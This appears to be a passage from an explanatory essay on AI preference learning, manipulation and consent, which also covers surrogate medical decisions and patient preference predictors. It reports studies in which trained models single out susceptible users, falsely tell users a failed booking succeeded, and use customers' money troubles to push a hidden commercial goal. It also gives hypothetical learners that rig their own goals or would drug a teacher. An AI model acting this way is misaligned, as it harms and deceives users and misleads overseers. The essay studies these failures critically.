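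The drawback is that people can no longer change the goal as they go. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, designers have to settle in advance whose answer counts and under what conditions, and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. If they get this wrong, the learner has no more reason to accept a correction than the office-supplies machine had. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

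Some people reply that a learner could not rig its own learning if it reasoned correctly about evidence. Conservation of expected evidence implies that such a learner can never expect a series of questions to raise the probability of a particular goal on average. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker", hearing her say it provides no new evidence. The child should already have weighed her opinion, along with the father's.

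This reply works if the learner treats an answer as evidence about something that is already true. It fails if the designers have programmed the learner so that the answer decides the matter, as the parents' answers do in the example. It also fails when asking forms the preference, because there is then no earlier fact for the answer to reveal.

Even where the reply works, it covers only averages. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a learner is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse that goal so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, each colour has a 50% chance of being the one the learner wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the learner reverses its goal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

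Preventing a learner from changing its goal does not necessarily protect its teacher. A learner whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile would have a reason to drug the teacher.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

A language model can learn to exploit its teachers without planning to, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with harmful urges, such as to take drugs again. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged the urge.

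Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the background information did not describe them as gullible. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training data, barely changed the therapist's behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings but backfired in one, where the model had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Without the filter, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped this, but the model began talking users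 out of the trip instead.

The users in the study were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to react as they did. The study therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Paid raters are probably harder to single out, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

Later work suggests that this kind of targeting depends on whether the model can tell users apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users in training, the model cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom the Reddit community had found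 at fault. Asking the model to say so if they were wrong gave posters little protection, since the rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 for those who made no request.

When the users' wishes were visible during training, the model behaved more as it had in the earlier study. It cleared at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. A model that predicts users' wishes more accurately could therefore avoid sycophancy with most users and concentrate it on those who reward it.

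A company's instruction to sell something can also lead a model to exploit what users disclose. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden commercial goal that went against the advice each would normally give. In one case, a customer short of money asked a model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With the goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

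Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. After adjusting for how often this happened without the hidden goal, Jiang and colleagues found that, among the nine open models, a customer who mentioned money trouble was 10.4 percentage points more likely to have it used against them than one who said money was no issue. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the option.

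Over many conversations, a system could also change what its users want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system appears to serve wishes that it has shaped. As users' wishes moved toward what the system predicted, its predictions of their answers would become more accurate, so accuracy alone could not show whether it understood its users or steered them.

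### Why a foreseen yes is not a yes

Suppose the user's preferences are settled, the assistant has had no influence on the user, and it is 99% sure that the user would agree to let it delete the folders. It could still lack permission. Consent is an act by which people change what others may do to them or their property, and the user has not yet done anything; only the assistant has made a prediction. Similarly, someone who correctly guesses that a neighbour would lend them a car, and takes it without asking, has taken it without permission.

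The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument in the 1970s about John Rawls's theory of justice, which derives principles from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In one of his examples, the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A buyer cannot demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday by arguing that the owner would have accepted on Monday.

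Dworkin accepted that a hypothetical agreement can show that an arrangement would have been in someone's interest. But the person's interest is then the reason for the arrangement, and the hypothetical agreement adds no further reason. Similarly, the assistant's forecast is good evidence that deleting the folders would benefit the user, but it does not authorize the assistant to delete them.

If the assistant carried out 1,000 deletions at this level of confidence, about ten would go against the user's wishes. On Dworkin's view, the user would not have consented to the other 990 either. Asking would let the user set conditions, reconsider, or refuse for no good reason, all of which an owner is normally entitled to do.

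### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors often have to make decisions for patients who are unconscious or have dementia and have left no instructions. In many countries, a relative must then try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the same decision is the right one. A better prediction helps only with the factual question.

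Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their representatives, usually relatives, tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives the patients had picked did no better, and neither did those who had discussed the matter with the patient. A later review of dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%.

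Shalowitz and colleagues compared the representatives with a simple rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In cases where both could be scored, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the representatives were right 78.4% of the time.

High agreement between predictions and answers can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, representatives predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a representative who always guessed yes would have done slightly better. Patients were more divided about joining one type of clinical trial, and predictions of their answers to that question were no better than chance.

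In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use public surveys about medical scenarios to infer a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this does not respect the patient as an individual, because it relies on other people's values.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Surveys might show that most young women would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept.

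Some critics objected that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives, who may correctly report what a patient wanted without knowing why. Others pointed out that patients may care how the decision is made as well as which treatment they get, and might not want anyone to infer their wishes from their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the predictor voluntary wherever possible.

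Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a dilemma for the personalised version. If a patient has written about their wishes, relatives and doctors should read those statements directly, because training a model on them loses information about when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether they were joking. If the patient has written nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from other people but still sounds like the patient. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that presents the patient's own statements for and against a treatment, with their dates and context.

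The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues, because a model might combine them better than a reader could. But relatives would find it hard to check such a prediction, while they could judge a quotation themselves.

### The case for acting on the best prediction

When nobody can ask the patient, someone else will still give the treatment or withhold it, whether or not anyone predicts what the patient would want. Following the best estimate of the patient's wishes seems more respectful than ignoring them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposal's supporters argue that critics should compare a predictor with the available alternatives, not with certainty. An early prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, about as accurate as typical relatives, and some patients have no relatives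 to consult.

Many of the people affected seem to agree. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know a patient's wishes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

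This case is compatible with Dworkin's argument. The prediction informs a decision that a relative or doctor already has the authority to make, so nobody has to pretend that the patient consented.

The case for acting without asking is weaker when asking is merely inconvenient. An AI assistant can usually reach its user, and a question about old folders takes a few seconds. But if the disk will fill up overnight and ruin the user's work, the assistant may have no time to ask. It could then act on its best prediction of the user's answer, in a way the user can reverse, such as moving the folders elsewhere, and report what it did.

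People can also give real consent in advance to decisions based on predictions. Earp and colleagues would ask patients, while they can still decide, whether they want a predictor, what data it may use and how much weight it should have. Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion that the predictor draft instructions for the patient to correct and approve before losing the ability to decide. An assistant could similarly draft standing rules about which files it may delete without asking. Once the user approves the rules, the assistant has permission to follow them. But if the assistant words the rules so that the user will approve them without understanding what they allow, the approval is worth little more than a careless click on a Claude Code permission prompt.
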